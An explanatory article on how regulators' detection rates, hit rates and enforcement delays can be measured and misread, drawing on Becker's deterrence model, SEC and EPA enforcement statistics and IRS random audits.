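# Detection rates and timeliness of enforcement as measures of whether a regulator works

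## What a detection rate is and what it says about a regulator

A detection rate is the share of all violations of a rule that the regulator finds. If 200 factories break a pollution limit in a year and the environmental agency finds 30 of them, its detection rate is 15%. Agencies that enforce rules on pollution, tax, workplace safety or personal data look for violations through inspections, public complaints and reports that firms must file about themselves, but these methods miss some violations. The newer laws on artificial intelligence depend on similar methods.

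Legislators, auditors and journalists often judge a regulator by how many violations it catches. That number depends both on how many violations occur and on how likely the regulator is to find each one. It also doesn't measure how quickly the regulator finds them. A leak adds one to the count whether the agency finds it within a week or after three years.

### The enforcement chain

Suppose a metal-plating workshop starts releasing untreated rinse water into a river in March. The agency may never visit. If it does, the inspector may come on a day when the workshop is idle, or may look at the wrong pipe. If an inspector does find the discharge, the agency's lawyers still have to prove it, the agency or a court has to impose a penalty, the workshop has to pay, and somebody has to fix the pipe and clean up the river. A case can fail at any of these steps, and each takes time.

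Many violations go undetected because nobody looks in the right place. Metzenbaum (2015), in *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement*, gives an example from Massachusetts, where she had been a senior environmental official. The state compared aerial photographs of its wetlands from different years and identified 850 acres of loss at 3,248 sites over a decade. Its inspectors had worked mostly from the road and had missed the many violations that were not visible from it. Staff spent 90% of their time on permit applications and inspections, while 80% of the loss occurred on land without a permit. By 2004 the state had concluded ten enforcement cases and ordered the restoration of 25 acres. Some of the loss may have been lawful, and one case can cover several sites, so ten divided by 3,248 is not a detection rate. Inspectors can also miss violations by looking at the wrong time.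 A local office of the US Coast Guard realised that most oil spills in its area happened at night, while all its inspections took place by day. Spills fell when it changed the timing of the inspections.

Cases that do reach an authority often end without a penalty. The privacy campaign group noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that on average 1.3% of cases before the European Union's data protection authorities result in a fine. A case may involve no violation, or may end with a correction and no fine, so the share of real violations that go unpunished is smaller than 98.7% by an unknown amount. The authorities' joint body, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2023), reported that complaints and investigations were growing in number and in legal and technical complexity, which makes proof slower.

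A fine may also go unpaid for years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. According to its public list of decisions, *Fines*, it had imposed €4.04 billion by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal in April 2026. The Commission imposed more than €530 million in 2025 and had collected €125,000 of it by the following January, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The companies may still have to pay, but so far the unpaid fines have cost them mainly lawyers' fees.

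Small cases can also be slow. An Irish inquiry into the University of Limerick, with a file number from 2019, led to a decision in December 2025. In the United States, the watchdog group EDGI examined 947 air pollution cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in the first year of the second Trump administration, and found that 87% relied on inspections from before the administration took office (Sellers, Nost and colleagues, 2026, *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*). A year's total of concluded cases therefore largely reflects inspections from earlier years.

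### The rates, worked through for 1,000 firms

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 240 of which have one violation each. In a year, it inspects 30 firms that it suspects of violations. Fifteen of them have violations, and the inspectors find 12 of the 15. The inspectors never report a false violation, and the regulator has no other source of information.

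| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate: share of firms that break the rule, whether or not anyone finds out | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| Hit rate: share of inspections that find a violation | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Inspection sensitivity (q): chance that one inspection finds a violation that is present | 12 ÷ 15 | 80% |
| Detection rate (p): share of all violations that the regulator finds | 12 ÷ 240 | 5% |

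The agency's hit rate of 40% sounds respectable even though its detection rate is 5%. The hit rate is the share of the agency's visits on which inspectors found a violation, while the detection rate is the share of all violations that the agency detected, and most violations were at firms no inspector visited. The number of detected violations D equals the detection rate p times the total number of violations V, here 0.05 × 240 = 12.

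The detection rate is the share of violators that the agency visits (15 of 240, or 6.25%) multiplied by the sensitivity of a visit (80%). The agency visits so few violators that even if better training raised sensitivity to 100%, the detection rate would be only 6.25%.

An agency's hit rate can rise while its detection rate falls. If the agency chose 600 firms at random and inspected them with the same skill, it would expect to visit 144 violators and detect about 115 of them. Its hit rate would drop from 40% to 19%, and its detection rate would rise from 5% to 48%. A minister who rewarded the agency for its hit rate would encourage it to cut its visits back towards 30.

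In this example, the agency knows only three of the numbers: 1,000 firms, 30 inspections and 12 violations found. It can calculate its hit rate from its own files. To calculate the violation rate, the sensitivity and the detection rate, it also needs the number of violations that nobody found, which it has to estimate by other means.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation until the regulator, or another named party, learns of it. If the plating workshop began its discharge in March and an inspector found it in November of the next year, the regulator's detection delay was 20 months. The party has to be named because a neighbour may have smelled the water after a week, and the workshop's manager may have known from the first day. The agency can calculate a delay for its 12 detected violations if it can establish when they began. It can't do so for the other 228, which are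 either continuing undetected or ended without anyone noticing.

### Deterrence and the violations that never happen

The discussion so far assumes a fixed number of violators, but in practice the number depends partly on what firms expect the regulator to do. The standard model comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). Becker treats an offence as a choice like any other, which a person makes if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere.

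In the simplest version, a firm gains g by violating and pays a fine F if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability p. With probability 1 − p it keeps g, and with probability p it is left with g − F. Its expected profit from the violation is

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − F) = g − pF.

The firm complies when the expected penalty, which is the detection rate p times the fine F, exceeds g, its gain from the violation. With a detection rate of 5% and a fine of $100,000, the expected penalty is $5,000, so any violation worth more than that to the firm is profitable on average.

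Becker's p is the share of all offences that end in conviction, so it covers every step from the first inspection to the verdict. If p is only the detection rate, then F has to be the average amount that detected violators pay, counting those who pay nothing, rather than the fine set by statute. In this example, the expected penalty is $2,500 if the agency collects from half of the violators it detects.

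Suppose the agency now doubles its detection rate to 10%, which raises the expected penalty to $10,000. If 180 of the 240 violators had stood to gain between $5,000 and $10,000, they now comply. Violations have fallen by three quarters, and the agency finds six of the remaining 60 violators, half as many as before. If it raised the detection rate until the expected penalty exceeded every firm's gain, no firm would violate, and the agency would have succeeded without finding any violations or collecting any fines. The detection rate could not then be calculated from past cases, because it would be zero divided by zero. It would still exist as a probability, since any firm that did violate would run a known risk of being caught, and that risk deters firms from violating.

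Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, society could reduce offences "almost at will" by raising the probability of conviction, p, close to 1 and setting the punishment, F, above the offender's gain. But inspectors and courts cost money. Offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to the product pF, so the cheapest policy in his model is a very low p with a very high F. On this reasoning, a detection rate of 5% does not prove that a regulator is failing.

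There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on that result. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. He also cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, though findings about crimes such as burglary may not apply to chemical companies. A firm also cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. And a threat that deters most firms does not prevent harm by the rest, some of which cannot be undone by a later payment.

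The simple condition also leaves out time, although the gain from many violations grows each month. If the workshop saves $500 a month by not treating its water, its savings exceed the expected penalty of $5,000 after ten months. An agency that would find the discharge within six months deters the workshop, and one that would take 20 months does not, even if p and F are the same for both.

Some firms break rules that they do not know about, so the prospect of a fine cannot deter them. New Hampshire sent trained summer interns to a random sample of businesses that handled hazardous waste, mainly to estimate a compliance rate. This also had effects that a table of penalties would not show. Metzenbaum reports that the visits greatly increased awareness of the rules, and that some trade associations and suppliers then gave their clients more help in following them.

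### Activity, compliance and harm as measures of success

There are three kinds of evidence that a regulator works. Activity is what the agency does, such as inspections, cases and fines. Compliance is the share of firms that follow the rule. Harm avoided is the pollution, injury or loss that the agency prevents.

Agencies usually report their activity first. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) begins its figures for fiscal 2025 with over 14,000 compliance monitoring activities, nearly 8,300 inspections, 2,127 concluded civil cases (the most in nine years) and more than $1.2 billion in penalties, restitution and other court-ordered payments. Sellers and colleagues, who are sharp critics of the administration, chose other measures of activity and reached a bleaker conclusion. They found that between the last year under Biden and the administration's first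 year, inspections under the main law on toxic chemicals fell from 1,284 to 834. Federal penalties in administrative cases fell from $68 million to $54 million, although the number of such cases rose. Both sets of figures count activity rather than the share of American facilities that obey the law, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

Compliance is harder to measure, but it can be done. In 1997 Massachusetts began to inspect random samples of dry cleaners, printers and photo processors, and it required every shop in these trades to certify its own compliance. Few dry cleaners had been checking for leaks or keeping proper records of their main solvent, but by 2000 more than 60% did. Because every dry cleaner in the state had to take part, there was no comparison group, so an evaluator cannot credit the whole improvement to the programme.

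Harm is the measure that matters most, and sometimes it can be observed directly. In 1995 the EPA's New England office announced that the lower Charles River in Boston would be fit for swimming within ten years. Volunteers collected monthly water samples for the agency at 37 points. When one reading was worse than the reading upstream and no permitted discharge explained the difference, engineers walked the pipes and found an illegal sewage connection. Within five years the river was safe for swimming 59% of the time, up from 19%. The agency missed its ten-year target, and weather also affects water quality, but the samples measured the pollution that the law was meant to reduce.

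The reasons for measuring activity rather than outcomes are mostly practical. An agency controls how many inspections it makes and can count them from its own files at the end of the year. Outcomes arrive late and have many causes, and the data are often poor, as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, acknowledges in its toolkit for inspection agencies. The OECD had earlier reviewed ten countries' outcome measures for environmental enforcement and could not identify a universally best set. Metzenbaum adds that officials fear punishment for missing a public target and that few agencies have an office for data analysis.

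Managers need activity counts to plan budgets, and a drop in inspections this year is an early warning of fewer cases later. But the counts do harm when they are used to judge success. The OECD toolkit warns that an agency judged by the violations it detects has an incentive to keep compliance low so that it has more to find. Metzenbaum describes a milder problem, in which local offices open cases over trivial violations because they fear their numbers will look weak. She argues that true success would lead to declining cases and penalties, though these would also decline if an agency stopped looking for violations.

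An evaluator therefore has to ask, in this order, what the regulator found, what it missed, how long after the violations began it learned of the ones it found, and whether a remedy was still possible by then. The number of violations found is usually the only figure on record, and it should be read alongside the number and type of inspections. Without an estimate of what the regulator missed, 12 detected violations could be nearly all that occurred or one in twenty. Whether a remedy is still possible depends on the kind of harm as well as the length of the delay. After 20 months an agency can still make the workshop treat its water, but it may be too late for people who drank from the river in the meantime.

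## Reading a count of detected violations

Because D = pV, a count of 160 detections could be a fifth of 800 violations or four fifths of 200. A stricter agency does not always have a higher count, because as p rises, deterrence reduces V, and beyond some point the count falls.

### One count that fits two regulators

Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, worked out this relationship in a model that builds on Becker's. An authority, such as a ministry, pays an agency to monitor firms. The agency chooses p. The firms know p, and each one violates if its gain g exceeds the expected penalty pF. The authority sees how many violators the agency detected, but not p or the total number of violators.

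The result depends on how much the gain varies from firm to firm. In the simplest case, gains range evenly from 0 to F. With a fine of $100,000, a tenth of the firms would gain less than $10,000 by violating, another tenth would gain between $10,000 and $20,000, and so on. If p is 0.2, the expected penalty is $20,000. The fifth of firms that would gain less than that comply, and the other four fifths violate. In general a share p of the firms complies and a share 1 − p violates. The agency detects a share p of the violators, so the detected violators, as a share of all firms, come to

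p × (1 − p).

For 1,000 firms this gives the following numbers.

| Detection rate p | Violators | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, the agency finds a larger share of the firms that violate, but fewer firms violate. The first effect is larger until p reaches 0.5, so the count rises to a peak of 250 and then falls. Any count between zero and 250 could therefore come from either a lax agency or a strict one. An agency that reports 160 detections may have missed 640 violators or 40. In the paper's title, the scapegoats are the few violators that a lax agency catches out of many, and the black sheep are the few firms that still violate under a strict one.

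The same rise and fall appears with many other distributions of gains, mainly provided that few firms would gain enough to violate even if they were certain to pay the fine. If gains ranged evenly up to twice the fine, half of the firms would violate even at p = 1, and detections would keep rising as p rose to 1. A reader who knew this distribution could infer p from the count. A count is therefore a better guide to an agency's effort where fines are too weak to deter many firms, but many violations also continue there.

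The model also assumes that firms judge p correctly. In practice, they need time to notice that an agency has become stricter. When an agency inspects more, V hardly changes at first, so the count is likely to rise in the first year and may fall later as firms adjust.

### Paying an agency for detections

Suppose the ministry wants a detection rate of 0.8 and offers the agency a bonus for reporting 160 detections. The agency can earn the bonus at p = 0.8 or p = 0.2, but 0.2 takes far fewer inspectors, so an agency that cares only about its pay and its costs will choose 0.2. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that when several levels of monitoring produce the same count, a payment that depends on the count can induce only the lowest of them. In the example, no such payment, however large, can raise p above 0.5, so at least half of the firms will violate. A client who paid private auditors of AI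 systems for each violation they found could face the same problem.

A higher fine does not solve the problem. If the ministry doubled the fine while gains stayed the same, an agency with a detection rate (p) of 0.2 would face 600 violators instead of 800 and would detect 120 instead of 160. But the count would now peak at p = 0.25, so the ministry could not get a higher detection rate by rewarding detections, and half of the firms would still violate at that rate. Becker's cheap policy of rare detection and very high fines works only if the government can set p and the fine (F) separately, and an agency rewarded for its detections will lower p when F goes up.

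Agencies work under numerical targets. Jonathan Adler, a critic of the EPA, listed some of the agency's targets for 1999 in the magazine Regulation (1998), including 2,030 inspections of stationary sources and 310 referrals for criminal prosecution. An agency can meet an inspection target whether or not it finds violations, so a strict agency is not penalized for deterring them, but an agency can also meet the target with short visits to easy sites. A referral target is harder to meet when an agency deters violations, because there are fewer offenders to refer.

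Many inspectors also care about the harm that violations cause, and Buechel and Muehlheusser extend the model to include such inspectors. They give the inspector a monitoring cost of c × p² and a dislike of violations equal to β times the share of firms that violate. Moving from p = 0.2 to p = 0.8 leaves the count and the pay unchanged, but adds 0.6c to the inspector's costs and removes 0.6β of displeasure, so an inspector whose β exceeds c prefers the stricter level. The ministry can then get any p from 0.5 upwards but can no longer get a lower one, which matters if the offence is trivial, such as a minor parking violation.

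Bonuses have a perverse effect on such an inspector. If the ministry pays r for each detection, the inspector's best choice is

p = (r + β) / (2(r + c)).

If c = 1 and β = 1.6, an inspector without a bonus chooses p = 0.8, so 200 of the 1,000 firms violate and the inspector detects 160. With a bonus of 2, the inspector chooses p = 0.6, so 400 firms violate and the inspector detects 240. The ministry sees detections rise by half and may conclude that the bonus worked, although violations have doubled. For an inspector with no dislike of violations, the same bonus raises p from 0 to one third, as the ministry intended. A ministry that doesn't know which kind of inspector it employs can't tell from the count whether the bonus has helped.

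These results are theoretical, and no one has shown how many real inspectors have a β above c. They also assume that the authority sees only the count. Buechel and Muehlheusser think this assumption fits anti-doping work and parking enforcement better than tax, where the authority is less of an outsider. A ministry that also sees the number and kind of inspections the agency made can often tell a p of 0.2 from a p of 0.8.

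### What an agency counts as one case

So far a detection has meant one violator, but in practice the agency decides what to count, and its choice can change the total a great deal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, reported a record 755 enforcement actions and a record $4.16 billion in monetary penalties for fiscal 2014, and presented both as signs of a very strong year. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, reviewed fifteen years of SEC enforcement actions and found that the rise came largely from how the SEC counted.

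The SEC counted every legal proceeding as an action. After it wins a fraud case against a broker, for example, it may open another proceeding to bar the broker from the industry, which counts as another action. Such follow-on proceedings usually concern the same defendant and the same misconduct. Their share of all actions grew from 23% to 34% over the period. An agency that brought 500 first proceedings every year would report about 649 actions at the lower share and 758 at the higher one, an increase of 17% with no increase in cases of misconduct. The share was larger in some categories, such as securities offerings, where 69 of the 144 actions that the SEC reported for fiscal 2010 were follow-on proceedings.

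The penalty total had similar problems. It included sums that restitution in a parallel criminal case had already offset, fines defendants paid to stock exchanges or to the brokers' own regulatory body, and penalties the SEC had waived because the defendant could not pay. Velikonja's adjusted figures show that enforcement was steady between 2002 and 2014. Enforcement had shifted towards strict-liability violations, which are easier to prosecute because the SEC need not prove intent.

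Velikonja calls the statistics invalid because the number of actions does not measure how much misconduct the SEC pursued, although readers assume it does. She calls them unreliable because the SEC compiles them inconsistently and could easily manipulate them. She traces the problem partly to Congress, which can cut the budget of an agency that misses its performance targets, and suggests that someone outside the agency should choose the indicators.

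The CFTC, which regulates futures markets, was a worse case than the SEC, whose relative openness made the study possible. The CFTC reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations. But it counted only investigations with a referral, so the figure had to be 100%.

### Violations that firms disclose themselves

Some counts include violations that the agency did not find. Under a 1995 EPA policy, a firm can avoid part of its fine if it discovers a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited the number of disclosures as evidence of success.

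*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared these disclosures with the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those in ordinary cases. The average fine, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, against $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. The unit of counting mattered here too. Of the 600 disclosed violations described in one EPA newsletter, 511 seem to have come from a single telephone company, GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

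The design of the policy may explain the pattern. An EPA fine has one part that takes back what the firm saved by violating and another for the gravity of the offence. Disclosure removes only the gravity part. If gravity makes up a share x of the fine F, a firm that discloses pays (1 − x)F. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, where p is the detection rate, so disclosure is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p. With a detection rate of 5%, gravity would have to make up more than 95% of the fine. That is plausible for a missing form, which saves a firm very little, but implausible for a factory that has saved millions by not treating its waste. The policy also excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm, so some of the difference follows from its rules.

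The comparison gives good reason not to add disclosures to inspectors' findings and count them all as detections, because disclosed paperwork errors can surge however many discharges remain concealed. Reporting violations can still matter, since firefighters need to know where acid is stored. The ordinary cases are also not a neutral standard, because they reflect where the EPA chose to look.

### When the count falls because enforcement worked

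The rising and falling curve suggests that a successful agency may report fewer violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found such an effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so Shimshack and Ward could observe violations in months without an inspection, which a count of inspectors' findings would have left out. They linked these reports to the fines, warnings and inspections in each of 23 jurisdictions.

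In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state was about two thirds lower than it would have been without the fine. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, and other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. The fines were modest, averaging $48,000. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

These estimates imply that in a state with 30 violations a year, one fine would cut that to about ten the following year. The regulator would then have fewer violations to find and fewer cases to bring, and an overseer looking only at yearly totals might conclude that it had become less strict. Evaluating only the fined mill would also miss most of the benefit.

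The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The data contain only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities. The estimated reduction shrinks to about 27% in the second year and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The mills also report their own violations, so the same fall would appear if fines led them to conceal their discharges. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing reported compliance after a fine in months with and without an inspector on site, and found no significant difference. This is evidence against simple concealment, but the check would miss a mill that quickly cut its discharge whenever an inspector arrived.

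### How targeting changes the hit rate

The hit rate corrects for the number of inspections but not for the choice of targets. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) shows how much that choice can matter. It uses quarterly data on 107,705 plants under the US Clean Air Act from 2007 to 2013. Regulators classed the plants as compliant, regular violators, or high-priority violators, whose offences were repeated or especially serious.

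| Status of the plant | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Increase in the chance of a recorded violation if an inspection takes place |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.6% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Regular violator | 27.2% | 6.3 percentage points |
| High-priority violator | 42.8% | 8.5 percentage points |

On these figures, 1,000 inspections of compliant plants would add about 21 recorded violations, and 1,000 inspections of high-priority violators would add about 85. An agency that moved half of its 1,000 inspections from compliant plants to high-priority violators would raise that number from about 21 to about 53. Its hit rate would more than double, although its inspectors were no more skilful and no plant had changed its behaviour. A later shift back towards compliant plants would cut the rate sharply, again without any change in skill or behaviour.

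The label "in compliance" also covers plants that regulators had not inspected on schedule. Blundell and colleagues apply it to 95.6% of the quarterly observations, including those for plants of unknown status, which had missed scheduled inspections but showed regulators no sign of a violation. A violator that nobody visits can keep a clean record for years. A known violator receives more visits, which lead to more recorded violations and can in turn prompt further visits. The records may then exaggerate the difference between the two plants.

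Targeting inspections at likely violators can mislead researchers as well as ministers. In the paper mill data, a simple comparison suggests that mills with more inspections in the past year were more likely to violate. Someone who relied on that comparison would conclude that inspections do harm. Once Shimshack and Ward allowed for the targeting, past inspections were associated with fewer violations.

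An agency with few inspectors will still usually prevent more pollution by targeting sites where it expects violations. But it should report targeted and routine inspections separately, because a combined hit rate changes with the proportion of inspections that are targeted.

### When a count is informative

Even an ambiguous count gives a minimum number of violations. If inspectors report no false violations and the agency counts each violation once, 160 detections mean that at least 160 violations occurred. If those violations were serious, they may be reason enough to act, whatever the detection rate.

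A count can also show a trend without anyone knowing p. If p stays the same from year to year, D rises and falls in proportion to V, so a drop from 160 detections to 120 means that violations fell by a quarter. Four conditions make this reading safe:

- **Stable rules.** The law defines a violation in the same way in both years, and the agency keeps the same unit of counting. A new reporting duty creates new violations overnight.
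- **Constant effort.** The agency makes the same number of inspections, of the same length and with the same methods. Better instruments raise the count even if firms behave as before.
- **Random selection.** The agency draws its targets by lot, so that a change in its hunches cannot change the result.
- **Published denominators.** Outsiders can see how many firms the law covers, how many inspections the agency made and how it chose the targets. Without these figures they cannot check the other conditions.

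Small counts can still change by chance. If an agency inspects 500 firms at random each year, a fall from 50 violations to 40 could easily be chance, but a fall from 50 to 20 almost certainly reflects a real decline in the violations inspectors can find.

Few agencies meet all four conditions, so most counts need at least one other figure. The table lists common patterns, two possible explanations for each, and the figure that would best help choose between them.

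| Pattern | One explanation | Rival explanation | Figure that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections rise | More firms violate | The agency inspects more, or inspects better | Violation rate in random inspections of constant quality |
| Detections fall | Fines have deterred firms | The agency has stopped looking | Number and type of inspections, with an independent measure of harm such as river samples |
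| Detections stay low for years | A strict agency faces few violators | A lax agency misses many violators | Share of a random sample of firms that violate |
| The hit rate rises | Compliance is getting worse | The agency has shifted towards known violators | Separate hit rates for random and targeted inspections |
| Enforcement actions reach a record | The agency has pursued more misconduct | The agency opens more proceedings per case | Number of distinct cases, with each one counted once |
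| Self-disclosures surge | Firms are auditing themselves thoroughly | Firms disclose minor errors and conceal serious ones | Disclosures by type and by fine before any reduction |
| Detections rise after the agency gains a bonus for them | Inspectors work harder | Inspectors deter less and so have more to find | Violation rate before and after the bonus |

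## Estimating missed violations with random, repeated and planted checks

An agency can estimate the violations missing from its records by investigating people or firms chosen at random. Long's *Measuring White Collar Crime* examined this approach for US income tax. The agency can also send a second inspector to sites already checked, or plant violations and count how many its inspectors find. In each case, the evaluator decides where the checks take place.

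### Random inspection

The agency lists every firm that the rule covers, draws a sample by lot, and inspects each firm in the sample with the same methods. Suppose it draws 100 of 1,000 firms and finds violations at 12. If inspectors never missed anything, about 12% of all firms would be violators, or 120. But suppose the sensitivity of an inspection, q, is 0.6. The 12 violators are then only 60% of those in the sample, which probably contained 20. In general,

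violation rate = (violators found ÷ firms inspected) ÷ q.

Dividing 0.12 by q, which is 0.6 here, gives 20%, so about 200 of the 1,000 firms are violators. If the agency's ordinary enforcement found 30 violators in the same period, its detection rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Without the correction for q, the estimate would have been 25%.

A different draw of 100 firms would have given a somewhat different result. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. For a share found in a random sample, the margin on each side is approximately

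1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) = 0.064.

The share of firms at which inspectors would find a violation is therefore between 5.6% and 18.4%. Dividing by 0.6 gives between 94 and 306 violators, so the detection rate is between 10% and 32%. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the agency catches most violators. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inspections. The number of firms matters much less, and 100 inspections give nearly as precise an estimate for 100,000 firms as for 1,000.

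A larger sample does not correct a wrong value of q. There are 300 violators and the detection rate is 10% if q is 0.4, but 150 violators and a rate of 20% if q is 0.8. An agency that has never measured q should publish estimates for several values of q.

The formula also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that isn't there. If they wrongly cite 2% of compliant firms, correcting for this lowers the estimate in the example from 200 violators to about 172. False citations distort the estimate far more when violations are rare. If only 1% of firms were violators, the same inspectors would cite 2.6% of firms, and about three quarters of those citations would be wrong.

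A random sample with no violations only puts an upper limit on the violation rate. If a share r of firms violates and inspectors miss nothing, the chance that 30 randomly chosen firms all turn out clean is (1 − r)³⁰, which is 5% when r is 9.5%. Thirty clean inspections therefore rule out rates above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but are compatible with any lower rate. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean inspections. If inspectors detect only 60% of violations (q = 0.6), the limit for 30 inspections rises to 16%. To rule out a violation rate above 1%, an agency would need about 300 clean inspections by perfect inspectors, or 500 by inspectors with a q of 0.6.

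The main drawback is that inspectors find nothing on most random visits. In the example, they found nothing on 88 of the 100 visits and could have spent that time on firms they suspected. Apart from a wrong q, the usual problem is an incomplete list of firms. Inspectors can't randomly select a workshop that never registered with the agency, and such a workshop may be more likely than others to break the rules.

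### What random tax audits find and miss

The most complete real example comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of individual tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The IRS groups returns by characteristics such as income and type of income, and samples some groups more heavily than others, including high earners, who are few but owe a lot of tax. It then weights the results so that they represent all taxpayers.

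*Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Staff first compare each sampled return with what employers, banks and others have reported about the taxpayer. If everything matches and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS accepts the return without contacting the taxpayer. It handles a few simple questions by post or telephone, and assigns complicated returns to an examiner who meets the taxpayer and may visit the business. The IRS always examines some items, typically those that no outside record can confirm. These audits usually cover more of the return than an ordinary audit does, which should raise q.

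Taxpayers report income much more accurately when someone else also reports it. The IRS estimates that they misreport 1% of income on which an employer both reports and withholds tax, and 55% of income with little or no outside reporting. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* reports a similar pattern from random audits in Denmark, where taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of income reported by third parties and 37% of self-reported income. A tax agency can therefore spend most of its auditors' time on self-reported income and lose little accuracy.

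The random audits also give good estimates for particular groups. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used them to study sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone. About 65% had under-reported their business income, by an average of $13,500, while 28% had reported it correctly and 7.5% had reported too much. Those shares have a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, but they reflect only what the auditors found.

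The sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and around 4,000 in most years since. The IRS now uses machine learning to choose the returns. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 from the whole population, where every return had a chance of selection, and chose 2,500 more because its models predicted a large change in the tax owed. The second group may bring in more money per audit, but it can't represent taxpayers in general. With simple random samples, going from 45,000 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about 5.5 times as wide.

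For tax year 2022, the latest with official figures, IRS (2024) put the gross tax gap, meaning tax owed but not paid on time, at $696 billion. Of this, $539 billion was tax left off returns filed on time, $63 billion was owed by people who did not file on time, and $94 billion was tax reported but not paid on time. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to bring in $90 billion, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. The $90 billion is 13% of the gross gap, but this is not a detection rate, because it includes late payments of tax that taxpayers had reported themselves.

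The IRS also said that compliance had held steady, with 85% of tax paid voluntarily and on time. But the 2022 figure is a projection, based largely on behaviour in audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and GAO noted that the preceding projections generally assume compliance rates have not changed. The steady rate is therefore mostly an assumption, and can't show whether taxpayers became more or less honest after 2016. An update was due in the autumn of 2025 but was delayed. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that the delay will make it harder to see the effects of recent changes in tax law and IRS staffing. When GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) appeared in September 2026, 2022 was still the latest tax year with an estimate of the total tax owed.

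The IRS has tried to measure how much unreported income its auditors miss. In its 1976 study, auditors worked without the documents that banks and other third parties had sent in, and the IRS later compared those documents with what the auditors had found. Of the unreported income that appeared in the documents, the auditors had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found, so q, measured in dollars rather than cases, was about 0.3. For years afterwards, the IRS multiplied the income that auditors had detected without such documents by 3.28.

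Today the IRS infers how much unreported income its examiners miss from differences in how much they find. It uses a joint statistical model of violation and detection that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed in the late 1980s. If one examiner regularly finds half as much unreported income as another on similar returns, the first is probably missing at least half of it. The model uses examiners who have each audited enough returns with the same kind of income, typically 15. The IRS then raises the total to what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this nearly doubled the estimate of under-reported individual income tax.

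| Source of under-reported tax | Found by auditors, $ billion a year | After adjustment, $ billion a year | Implied share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual income tax | 145 | 278 | 52% |
| Sole proprietors | 34 | 80 | 43% |
| Rents and royalties | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | 24% |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 22% |

The shares in the last column are rough because the dollar amounts are rounded, but they suggest that using a single q for all violations would cause large errors. Correcting capital gains with the overall 52%, for example, would give about $8 billion instead of $18 billion.

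Officials told GAO that they did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. It would be too low if even the best examiners miss some forms of evasion. It would be too high if some examiners wrongly report evasion, because the model could treat their mistakes as skill. The IRS publishes no margin of error for the tax gap. A follow-up note to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS was working on a new method for estimating undetected income and planned to use it in a publication in summer 2026.

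There is good evidence that the random audits missed nearly all the foreign accounts hidden by the richest taxpayers. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied people who disclosed hidden foreign accounts after the US government began a crackdown in 2008. Random auditors had already examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 of them and flagged fewer than five, which implies a q of about 4% at most. The group is small, and the figure is biased downward because the group excludes anyone whom an earlier audit had caught and corrected. But among the rich in general, the audits also detected foreign accounts far less often than the later disclosures revealed them.

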